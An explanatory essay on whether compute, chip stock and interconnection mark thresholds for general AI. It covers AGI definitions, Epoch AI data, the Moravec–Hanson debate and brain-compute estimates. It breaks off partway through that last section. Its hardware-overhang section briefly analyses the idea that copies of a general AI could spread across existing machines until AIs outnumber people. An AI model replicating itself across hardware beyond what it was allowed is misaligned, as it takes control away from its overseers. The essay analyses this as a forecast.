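# Whether Compute and Interconnection Thresholds Mark Transitions to General AI

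## What would count as a threshold for general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about whether one exists yet, partly because they define it differently. Two claims link its arrival to computer hardware, and people often treat them as one.

One is the spread claim, that the growing stock of computers in the world is a sign that general AI is coming. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), long reasoned in roughly this way. He took from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil the idea that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, as IBTimes UK recounted in *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). Such growth would reward anyone who found algorithms able to exploit it, so somebody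 probably would find them. In this argument, hardware leads to general AI only indirectly, by creating an incentive to find those algorithms. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, connected the two more directly in September 2026. He declared in a post that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*. Huang sells those processors, and TechRadar, in *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*, took the post partly as a sales pitch.

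The other is the threshold claim, that general AI needs a certain amount of computing power, joined by fast enough connections, and that the transition comes when someone assembles it. People who hold this view sometimes attach numbers. One estimate, which appears in the online discussion of the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, is that training an early AGI would take 3×10³⁰ to 3×10³⁵ operations, a 100,000-fold range. According to a 2023 report by the Chinese technology site IThome, Legg thought computing power had already reached the necessary level, and that the next step was to train models on more data than a person meets in a lifetime. If he was right, passing the hardware threshold did not immediately produce general AI.

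### Four quantities called compute

"Compute" is the field's word for computing work. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two real numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. Missing this difference causes a good deal of confusion.

| Quantity | Unit | Everyday comparison |
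|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity: all the machines of a kind in the world, added together | FLOP/s | The earth that all the excavators in a country could shift in an hour |
| Speed of one machine | FLOP/s | The earth that one excavator can shift in an hour |
| Training compute: all the work that goes into producing one model | FLOP | The total earth that crews moved to build one road |
| Inference compute: the work of running the finished model | FLOP per word or per task | The fuel a car burns on each trip along that road |

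*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, provides figures for Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip at the time. Its peak speed was about 3×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that speed, a hundred thousand A100s would need about 3,000 years to perform 3×10³⁰ operations. Newer chips are faster, but installed capacity still becomes training compute only when somebody devotes a great many machines to one model for a long time. A billion laptops, for example, count toward the world's capacity but may contribute nothing to any model.

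As models get larger, training compute also grows faster than inference compute. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and one run of the model takes roughly as many operations as it has parameters. A model with 100 times as many parameters therefore takes about 100 times as much compute to run. To be worth building, it also needs about 100 times as much training text, so it takes about 10,000 times as much compute to train. Barak guessed that imitating a human worker would take 100,000 to a million runs an hour, counting unspoken thinking and discarded attempts. For a model with ten trillion parameters, that would have cost $100 to $1,000 an hour at 2022 prices. A developer could therefore have enough compute to build a general AI that is too expensive for anyone to use.

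Developers use training compute in two main stages. In pretraining, a language model processes text and computes, at each point, a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of pieces.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a computer program that has to pass certain tests. A checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the compute at this stage is used for inference, because the model has to run to produce the attempts, so training and inference are less separate than they appear in the table.

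### Bandwidth and latency

Chips that share a job exchange intermediate results over links, collectively called the interconnect. A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency is the delay before the data begin to arrive. A van full of hard disks, for example, has high bandwidth but a latency of hours.

The time to deliver a message of *n* bytes over a link with latency *L* and bandwidth *B* is roughly

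*T* = *L* + *n*/*B*.

Suppose a link carries 100 gigabytes per second with a delay of five microseconds. A one-gigabyte message takes about ten milliseconds, nearly all of it due to limited bandwidth, while a 100-byte message takes about five microseconds, nearly all of it latency. Engineers can add bandwidth by laying more cables side by side, but this doesn't reduce latency, which has a minimum set by the speed of light. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres.

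A threshold for "connectivity" therefore cannot be one number. Anyone proposing one has to specify the bandwidth, the latency, and what messages the machines need to exchange. The internet lets nearly every computer reach nearly every other, but that does not determine any of these requirements.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only a marker

"General AI needs X" can mean at least three things, and different observations would count against each.

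A necessary threshold is a level below which general AI cannot exist. A single general AI built with less would refute the claim that the level is necessary. Compute requirements depend on the method, because a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations, and researchers are still looking for better algorithms. A claim of necessity might hold for every possible method, which is very hard to establish, or only for the methods known in a particular year, in which case it may not apply to later ones. The absence of any general AI below the level doesn't prove much, since there may be none above it either.

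A sufficient threshold guarantees general AI to whoever reaches it, so a system above the threshold that is not general would refute the claim. Compute alone cannot be sufficient, because a data centre could spend 10³⁰ operations multiplying random numbers and produce nothing intelligent. Defenders of the claim need to add a recipe (this much compute, spent on this kind of model, with this much text), and the guarantee then depends partly on the recipe. Barak assumed for the sake of argument that scale was enough, and estimated that a system close to one that could replace many workers would need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. But Barak concluded that generally useful AI would take more than scale. It would also have to remember what happened yesterday or last year, and stay on course through a long exchange, where a 5 percent chance of error at each step soon becomes ruinous.

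A marker threshold is weaker because it is only a level that tends to coincide with general AI. One exception would not refute it, but a missing association would count against it, such as if models above the level were general no more often than models below it, or if the association faded as smaller training runs caught up. Some evidence supports compute as a marker of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that the abilities of AI systems correlate highly with pretraining compute. However, a correlation along the whole range does not make any one level special, even though legislators who write compute figures into law have to pick one.

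The spread claim is also a marker claim about the world's installed capacity. It would lose support if that capacity grew for years without AI systems becoming more general, or if the big gains in generality came while capacity stayed flat.

A compute level could be necessary for general AI whether the change there is sharp or gradual. A sharp change would resemble a phase transition, such as water freezing within a sliver of a degree. If the change is gradual, the exact threshold would be a convention, like the height at which a growing child counts as tall. To test for sharpness, researchers could train a series of models the same way at closely spaced levels of compute and give them all the same tests. A steady rise in scores through the supposed threshold would count against a sharp change, while flat scores followed by a jump would count against a gradual one.

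The evidence Barak had in 2022 was mixed. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, each tenfold increase in model size tended to add a similar number of points to the average score. If that pattern held, a machine at the level of a sixth-grader would be followed a year later by one at the level of a seventh-grader, not an Einstein. But on some tasks, the largest models, such as Google's PaLM, improved faster than that. Scaling laws describe a smooth decline in prediction error as compute grows, but particular abilities may still appear abruptly.

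### Which general AI?

These tests all require a definition of what the machine has to do. In the earliest known use of the term, in 1997, Mark Gubrud, writing about military technology, described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". This makes a hardware threshold necessary by definition. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes Gubrud's wording but rejects the approach, arguing that a definition should concern what a system can do and leave open how it does it. If general AI is defined by its abilities, how much hardware it needs is a question for evidence.

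Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. They rate a system by its breadth and by how its performance on most cognitive tasks compares with that of adults who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The tasks include learning new skills but exclude physical work. In September 2023 they rated the leading language models as Emerging. They also showed that well-known definitions of AGI correspond to different levels. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fits Virtuoso best, while Legg's fits Competent. So two people could agree on every measurement of a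 model but disagree about whether it is AGI, and therefore put the compute threshold in different places. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they neither propose a specific set of tasks nor fix the share a system must pass.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten broad abilities drawn from psychology, each worth 10 percent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Individual abilities improved very unevenly, though the totals suggest gradual progress. Mathematics rose from 4 points out of 10 to 10, while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would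 still have a kind of amnesia.

If memory needs a different design, more compute spent on the old design may never supply it, in which case no compute threshold would be sufficient for general AI. Developers partly get around the gap by letting a model work from a very long text, but in the standard design inference compute grows with the square of the text's length. The scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still showed nothing newer than GPT-5, and later models are far stronger. The case for checking abilities one by one has held up better, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, also starts from a taxonomy of human cognition.

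Legg sets a lower bar, "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. Legg described how to recognise general AI in a 2023 interview that Patel published as *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The system would take a wide range of cognitive tests, and if it matched people on all of them, people would try hard to find a task where it falls short. If they could not, Legg would consider it an AGI for practical purposes.

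Since 2011, Legg has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, and in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that figure for minimal AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher threshold. AGI must have every cognitive capability humans have, including those of an Einstein or a Mozart, as well as physical skill. Marcus (2026) quotes this definition with approval in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April, he had named continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. More chips might help with all three, but none is simply a shortage of chips.

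Others think general AI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in 2023, on the grounds that language models could already handle a very wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliability was not enough. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the view when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In an interview recorded before the launch, Brockman thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would meet most people's bar for AGI, according to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If the transition were sharp, the people who built the models should be able to date it more precisely. Legg called declarations that AGI had arrived premature.

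The AGI Society, a research association, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Both scores came from the same training compute, so anyone inferring a training threshold from a test result has to fix the conditions of inference first. Even then, ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, warns that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

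## Whether more computers in the world mean general AI is near

The claim that more computers in the world mean general AI is near can be tested against decades of rapid growth in the number of computers. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that all the world's general-purpose computers combined could carry out 6.4×10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and is roughly comparable to a FLOP. The total had grown by 58 percent a year since 1986.

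In a passage that Mother Jones (2011) reprinted, the paper also puts this total in the same ballpark as the largest number of nerve impulses one human brain can produce in a second, which it gives as 10¹⁷. The total, 6.4×10¹⁸ instructions per second, is 64 times that number. At a growth rate of 58 percent a year, the world's computers would have reached 10¹⁷ instructions per second around 1998. Nerve impulses and instructions are different things, and other ways of rating a brain give very different numbers. But if general AI arrived once the world's computers matched one brain by this measure, it would have appeared in the late 1990s.

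Growth of 58 percent a year from 1986 to 2007 multiplies the total by about 15,000. AI programs improved in those years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and banks had software that could read handwritten cheques. But Deep Blue could not read a cheque, and no program in 2007 could do most of what people do. This record should count against the spread claim. Scaruffi (2018) makes a similar point in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, writing that exponentially faster cars might eventually approach the speed of light but none would turn into an elephant.

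A defender can reply that most of those machines were office computers running spreadsheets, and that the relevant measure is the stock of chips built for AI.

### The stock of AI chips

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, covers the specialised chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up most of the total. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that is precise enough for much AI work.

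Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, capable of roughly 4×10²² operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. About 3,200 H100s would match the combined raw operations per second of all the world's general-purpose computers in 2007, although an 8-bit operation does less than a typical instruction.

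Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed a little more recently. Capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

These figures come from specifications on paper, and even for chips built for AI, there is no single figure for how much computing the world has, because the total depends on the measure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Epoch AI's work, describes an index of how many requests a chip could serve at once while a model works through long tasks. Each request comes with about 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) already in memory, so the result depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. By this index, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in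 the same year. One of Nvidia's newer chips, the GB300, counts as eight of the older H200s, a much bigger advantage than its peak arithmetic speed suggests. In a check with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the throughput the index predicted.

AI systems became much more general in these years, which fits the spread claim. In an August 2026 newspaper feature, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues link each leap in AI to a jump in computing power and expect about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled the following year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Companies bought many of these chips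 because AI had already improved, so the stock of chips is partly a result of progress and a poor early warning of it.

### Large pools of hardware that produced nothing general

Folding@home uses volunteers' spare computer time to simulate how proteins move. When the coronavirus spread in early 2020, so many people joined that by April the project reported about 2.4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A month later OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that took about 3×10²³ operations to train. In theory, Folding@home could have done that much arithmetic in a day and a half.

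In practice, Folding@home had neither the right program nor the right connections. The project's servers send each volunteer's computer a short stretch of simulated motion, the computer works on it alone, often for hours, and the researchers combine the results statistically. The computers never need to exchange data with one another. Language models are usually trained on machines that have to combine their adjustments to the parameters after every step. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would need more than three days to send them once, and training takes many thousands of steps. Researchers have since found methods that exchange much less data, but nobody was running them on Folding@home in 2020.

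Bitcoin mining is an even bigger pool of computation. Miners compete to find a number that gives a small enough result when scrambled by a fixed formula, and they can find one only by guessing. In 2025 the network made about 10²¹ guesses per second. Each guess takes around 4,000 simple whole-number operations, so the network performed roughly 4×10²⁴ operations per second, about a hundred times the combined peak rate of all the AI chips sold by the end of that year. This total is not a sign of general AI, because a mining chip has the scrambling formula built into its circuits and can't be programmed to do anything else, including run a language model.

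Phones and personal computers don't have that limitation, since they can run almost any program. But they belong to billions of people, and each has little memory and a slow connection, far from any collection of training text. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, met a small version of this problem with office workstations. Replying to Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, he recalled running learning programs on a few dozen machines for weeks over the holidays. He couldn't do it routinely because the machines' users complained about the slowdown.

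Moravec's experience with the Connection Machine is more instructive, because the hardware was in one place and some of its makers had AI in mind. The computer had thousands of tiny processors joined in a grid. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at its manufacturer, trying half a dozen ways to make a robot's mapping program run on a model with 4,096 processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two grids of data that did not match, and the processors spent most of their time waiting for one another. He never got more than about 40 million useful instructions per second from the machine, twice the 20 million his desktop computer managed. It was very good at problems that fitted its grid.

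### From the world's stock to a single training run

The hardware behind leading models is much more concentrated than the world's computers. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, based on the sum of the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was under two fifths of the 16 million probably running at the time. Much of the rest was used to recommend videos and advertisements, run smaller companies' models, or do scientific work.

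A single data centre holds even less computing power, though the largest are growing fast. The largest had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million.

The amount of compute that goes into one model is smaller still, so the world's total stock is a very poor guide to the size of the largest model. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At peak speed, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have done that much work in a little over four hours. Developers now disclose little about their training runs, so there may well be larger ones, but even a run a hundred times larger would take less than three weeks of the world's capacity.

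Training compute itself is a better record for that. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates for over a hundred notable systems going back to the 1950s. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in step with improvements in chips. It then doubled about every six months as researchers adopted deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of adjustable numbers. Around late 2015, companies also began training a separate group of very large models, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as was usual at the time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which continues this series, showed training compute growing 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2025.

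| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's general-purpose computing | 1986–2007 | 1.6× | Hilbert and López |
| World's AI chips | 2022 onwards | 3.3× | Emberson |
| World's AI chips | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, notable models | before 2010 | 1.5× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, notable models | 2010–2022 | 4× | Sevilla and colleagues |
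| Training compute, notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.4× | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, leading language models | 2020 onwards | 5× (range 4× to 6×) | Epoch AI |

The break around 2010 came when people started spending far more on individual models, which they have kept doing. Nothing comparable happened to the world's computers that year, which matters for the claim that more computers mean general AI is near. Better chips explain only a small part of the growth. A dollar of AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, while training compute has grown 5-fold. Most of the difference comes from using more chips at once. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects that contribution to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense.

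The world's stock of AI compute does limit how much developers can use, and they are getting closer to that limit. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies have a fifth of the world's working AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third annually and reaches about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI warns that the leading companies would then have to slow down or pay for a much faster expansion of the whole industry. Until recently, the total grew more slowly than training compute without holding it back, but that won't continue indefinitely.

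### Does the typical computer matter, or the largest?

Moravec had argued that AI did not advance for thirty years because its researchers' computers got no faster. The pioneers had machines that performed about a million instructions per second in 1960, and a typical AI workstation in 1990 was no faster, though far cheaper. In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec which computer was supposed to determine the rate of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the largest one available to anybody in the field, Moravec needed to show that this had not become faster either, and Hanson thought AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990.

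Moravec answered that AI had never been able to afford a serious supercomputer. The few that existed were mostly used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Moving the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories to the remaining 1 percent would have given each of those 100 times the computing power, but this was only about a seven-year lead, and the political reaction would probably have cost the field 90 percent of its funding. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's own logic this would still have been worthwhile.

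Moravec then worked out a small model. He assumed that full human-level AI needed 10¹⁴ instructions per second (his estimate for the brain), that a researcher's workstation started at 10⁸, and that the cost of computing halved every year. The workstation has to become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings and so 20 years. If funders give each remaining researcher *k* times as much computing, AI becomes possible in about year

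20 − log₂ *k*.

Firing half the researchers to double the computing power of each who remains would save one year. Keeping one in eight, each with eight times as much, would save three. Ten researchers with supercomputers a hundred times as powerful could have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that they could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

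Hanson called this the start of a model. It still lacked a production function, here a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers and machines would produce. He also noted that if adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

The logarithm makes concentration look like a poor investment only because Moravec assumed that computing would get cheaper very quickly. Performance per dollar has recently doubled every 1.7 years. At that rate, a hundredfold concentration of computing power gains about eleven years instead of seven, and developers have behaved as if that gain were worth the money.

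For final training runs, the size of the largest computer has clearly mattered more than the number of computers. The A100 chip of 2020 had a peak speed above the level Moravec had set, and a well-equipped researcher could have had one at his desk, but it would have needed more than thirty years to train GPT-3. Many separate attempts, which Moravec likened to lottery tickets, have mattered too. Epoch AI notes that most of the research and development compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer needs many smaller trials to decide what model to build, as well as one very large machine to train it.

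Hanson's other objection has held up less well. Many AI researchers had avoided problems such as vision, which seemed to need fast computers, and chosen ones that seemed to need knowledge. He suggested that progress on those might have nothing to do with hardware. Moravec replied that intelligence needed both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Neither discussed the possibility that a program could acquire the knowledge by predicting text, in which case a faster computer would also help it acquire more.

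### How the spread of computers can help indirectly

That kind of learning needs a great deal of digital text, which people produced on ordinary computers. Hilbert and López found that 94 percent of the world's stored information was already digital in 2007, and that the total amount stored was growing by 23 percent a year. Most of GPT-3's training text came from the web, so what people typed on their phones and laptops contributed a lot to its training, even though the processors in those devices did none of the computation.

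Mass markets also paid for the chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in about six days on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. This image-recognition network persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. Sales to gamers had funded years of work on a processor that happened to be good at the arithmetic neural networks need. AlexNet is probably the best example for the spread claim, because cheap, widely available hardware made the experiment possible for a small university group. But the connection is loose, since millions of people owned such cards and very few of them were doing anything that led towards general AI.

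Cheap machines also bring more people into the field, and so more of the chances at a discovery that Moravec compared to lottery tickets. They also create customers for AI products. Revenue from those products now pays for much of the expansion, with spending on AI chips and data centres approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

These routes take time and work at different speeds. Web text accumulated over decades before anyone trained GPT-3 on it, while revenue from ChatGPT affected chip orders within months. Even if each route did help, it would be very hard to use a graph of the world's computers to predict when general AI will arrive.

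### If the hardware is already there

A large stock of computers might also determine how suddenly the world changes once somebody has a general AI program. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg started from an argument made by Moravec and several other earlier writers that computing power equal to a human brain's will become cheap, and that the software will probably follow within two decades. They reasoned that if software turns out to be the harder part, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers work on the program, so when they succeed, they can run it very fast or in many copies. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, the first general AI will be expensive to run, and its effects will spread more gradually as costs fall.

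In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the surplus a "computing overhang", now better known as a hardware overhang. They thought copies of the program could spread across existing machines until AIs outnumbered people. On this view, years in which computers multiply without general AI appearing are not reassuring, because they make the eventual change more abrupt. Legg's 2023 opinion that there was already enough computing power implies at least some overhang.

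Barak's guess about imitating a human worker with a ten-trillion-parameter model comes to between 3×10¹⁴ and 3×10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported roughly 11 million to 115 million such workers at peak speed, and considerably fewer in practice. This is a large workforce, but far smaller than the human population. If the stock of chips kept doubling every nine months, the higher figure would take between four and five years to reach eight billion.

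Current methods also create a smaller overhang. If a company spends 100 days on a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, its machines perform about 6×10¹⁹ operations per second. When the run ends, the same machines could support roughly 20,000 to 200,000 of Barak's workers. The first company to train a general AI this way could therefore run more than a handful of copies immediately.

Since 2012, developers have trained a long series of increasingly capable models, and companies have built the hardware for them along the way. This history doesn't much resemble the strong version of the argument, in which a program is finished and can suddenly run on vast amounts of idle hardware. AI chips are also in short supply. The price of renting one for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI attributed the shortage mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who wanted to run millions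 of copies of a new system would have to outbid people already using those machines for valuable work.

There is better evidence for a mild overhang. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the index of overall ability in Epoch AI's dashboard, leading models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. The chips needed for this existed before the method did. But the result was faster steady progress, far short of the explosion that Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind.

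John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, held the extreme form of this position decades earlier. He supervised Moravec's research at Stanford in the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were already sufficient and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec had found that the department's mainframe was far too slow even for simple vision in real time, and he concluded the opposite. By Moravec's account, McCarthy's attitude influenced generations of students and was one reason AI researchers went without faster machines, though lack of money mattered much more.

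If McCarthy was right, we can't use the growth of computing to predict when general AI will arrive, because it depends on a breakthrough by someone like Einstein, which nobody can schedule. General AI could also arrive suddenly, since the world's computers would already be able to run it. Moravec instead expected AI to improve steadily and the arrival date to depend on the price of hardware.

Moravec's forecast has done better on the whole, although reaching his hardware levels was never enough. By the mid-1980s he thought ten trillion operations per second would match a brain. Virginia Tech passed that in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, and general AI did not follow. Researchers then lacked mainly ideas, as McCarthy would have predicted. The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, dates from 2017, and better methods have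 since greatly reduced the compute needed for a given result.

But these ideas mostly showed people how to make good use of much more computing, and no one has come close to general AI on a machine from the 1970s. Even if it could store a model with a trillion parameters, a computer that performs a million instructions per second would need about twelve days to produce each word. McCarthy was imagining a completely different kind of program. Such a program may exist, but fifty years of not finding it make that less likely.

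## The human brain as a yardstick for computing power and communication

The human brain is the only object everyone agrees is generally intelligent, so most people who estimate the hardware threshold start there. They estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work, then look up when computers became that fast. At best, this method shows that a certain speed is enough, given the right program. It can't show that a slower machine would fail, because evolution may not have produced the most efficient way to think.

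### Moravec's estimate

The 10¹⁴ instructions per second in Moravec's exchange with Hanson came from the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells that lines the back of the eyeball. It is a part of the brain that scientists understand fairly well, and roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

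100 × 10⁶ × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step, in which Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume, is the weakest. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons (nerve cells) as the retina, 100 billion compared with 100 million. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹², a hundredth of his estimate. The figure he had favoured in the mid-1980s, 10¹³, lies between the two.

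Moravec also checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

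Moravec had better evidence that particular skills need particular computing speeds. A robot could follow a white line on the ground at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text began to work well at around 10 MIPS, using hand-made rules for the shapes of letters, and above 100 MIPS they could learn new typefaces from examples. Moravec concluded from cases like these that AI advances only as fast as its researchers' machines, a claim that Hanson questioned.

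The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he expected their successors to exceed it in ten years. But he didn't expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore focused on when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

Moravec's hardware forecast was very good. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, and in 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090, that performs about 8×10¹³ operations per second. His economic reasoning was less accurate, since companies now spend far more than tens of millions of dollars on computers for AI. One trained model can serve millions of customers, so its owner doesn't compare its cost with one person's wage. Moravec partly foresaw this. He imagined factory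 computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would train the programs once and copy them into every robot, but he didn't include those computers when he estimated his date.

### Why estimates of the brain differ so much

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* collected several extrapolations of this kind, based on the retina, the circuits that locate sounds and a piece of the cerebellum. They gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, which he rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be safe. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020, but the gaming card of 2022 was still more than a hundred times too slow. He expected human-level AI to follow by 2029.

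The most thorough survey is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compares four methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

The method he trusts most counts the operations a computer would need to reproduce what the brain's parts do. Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses (spikes) across junctions called synapses. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike at each synapse. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

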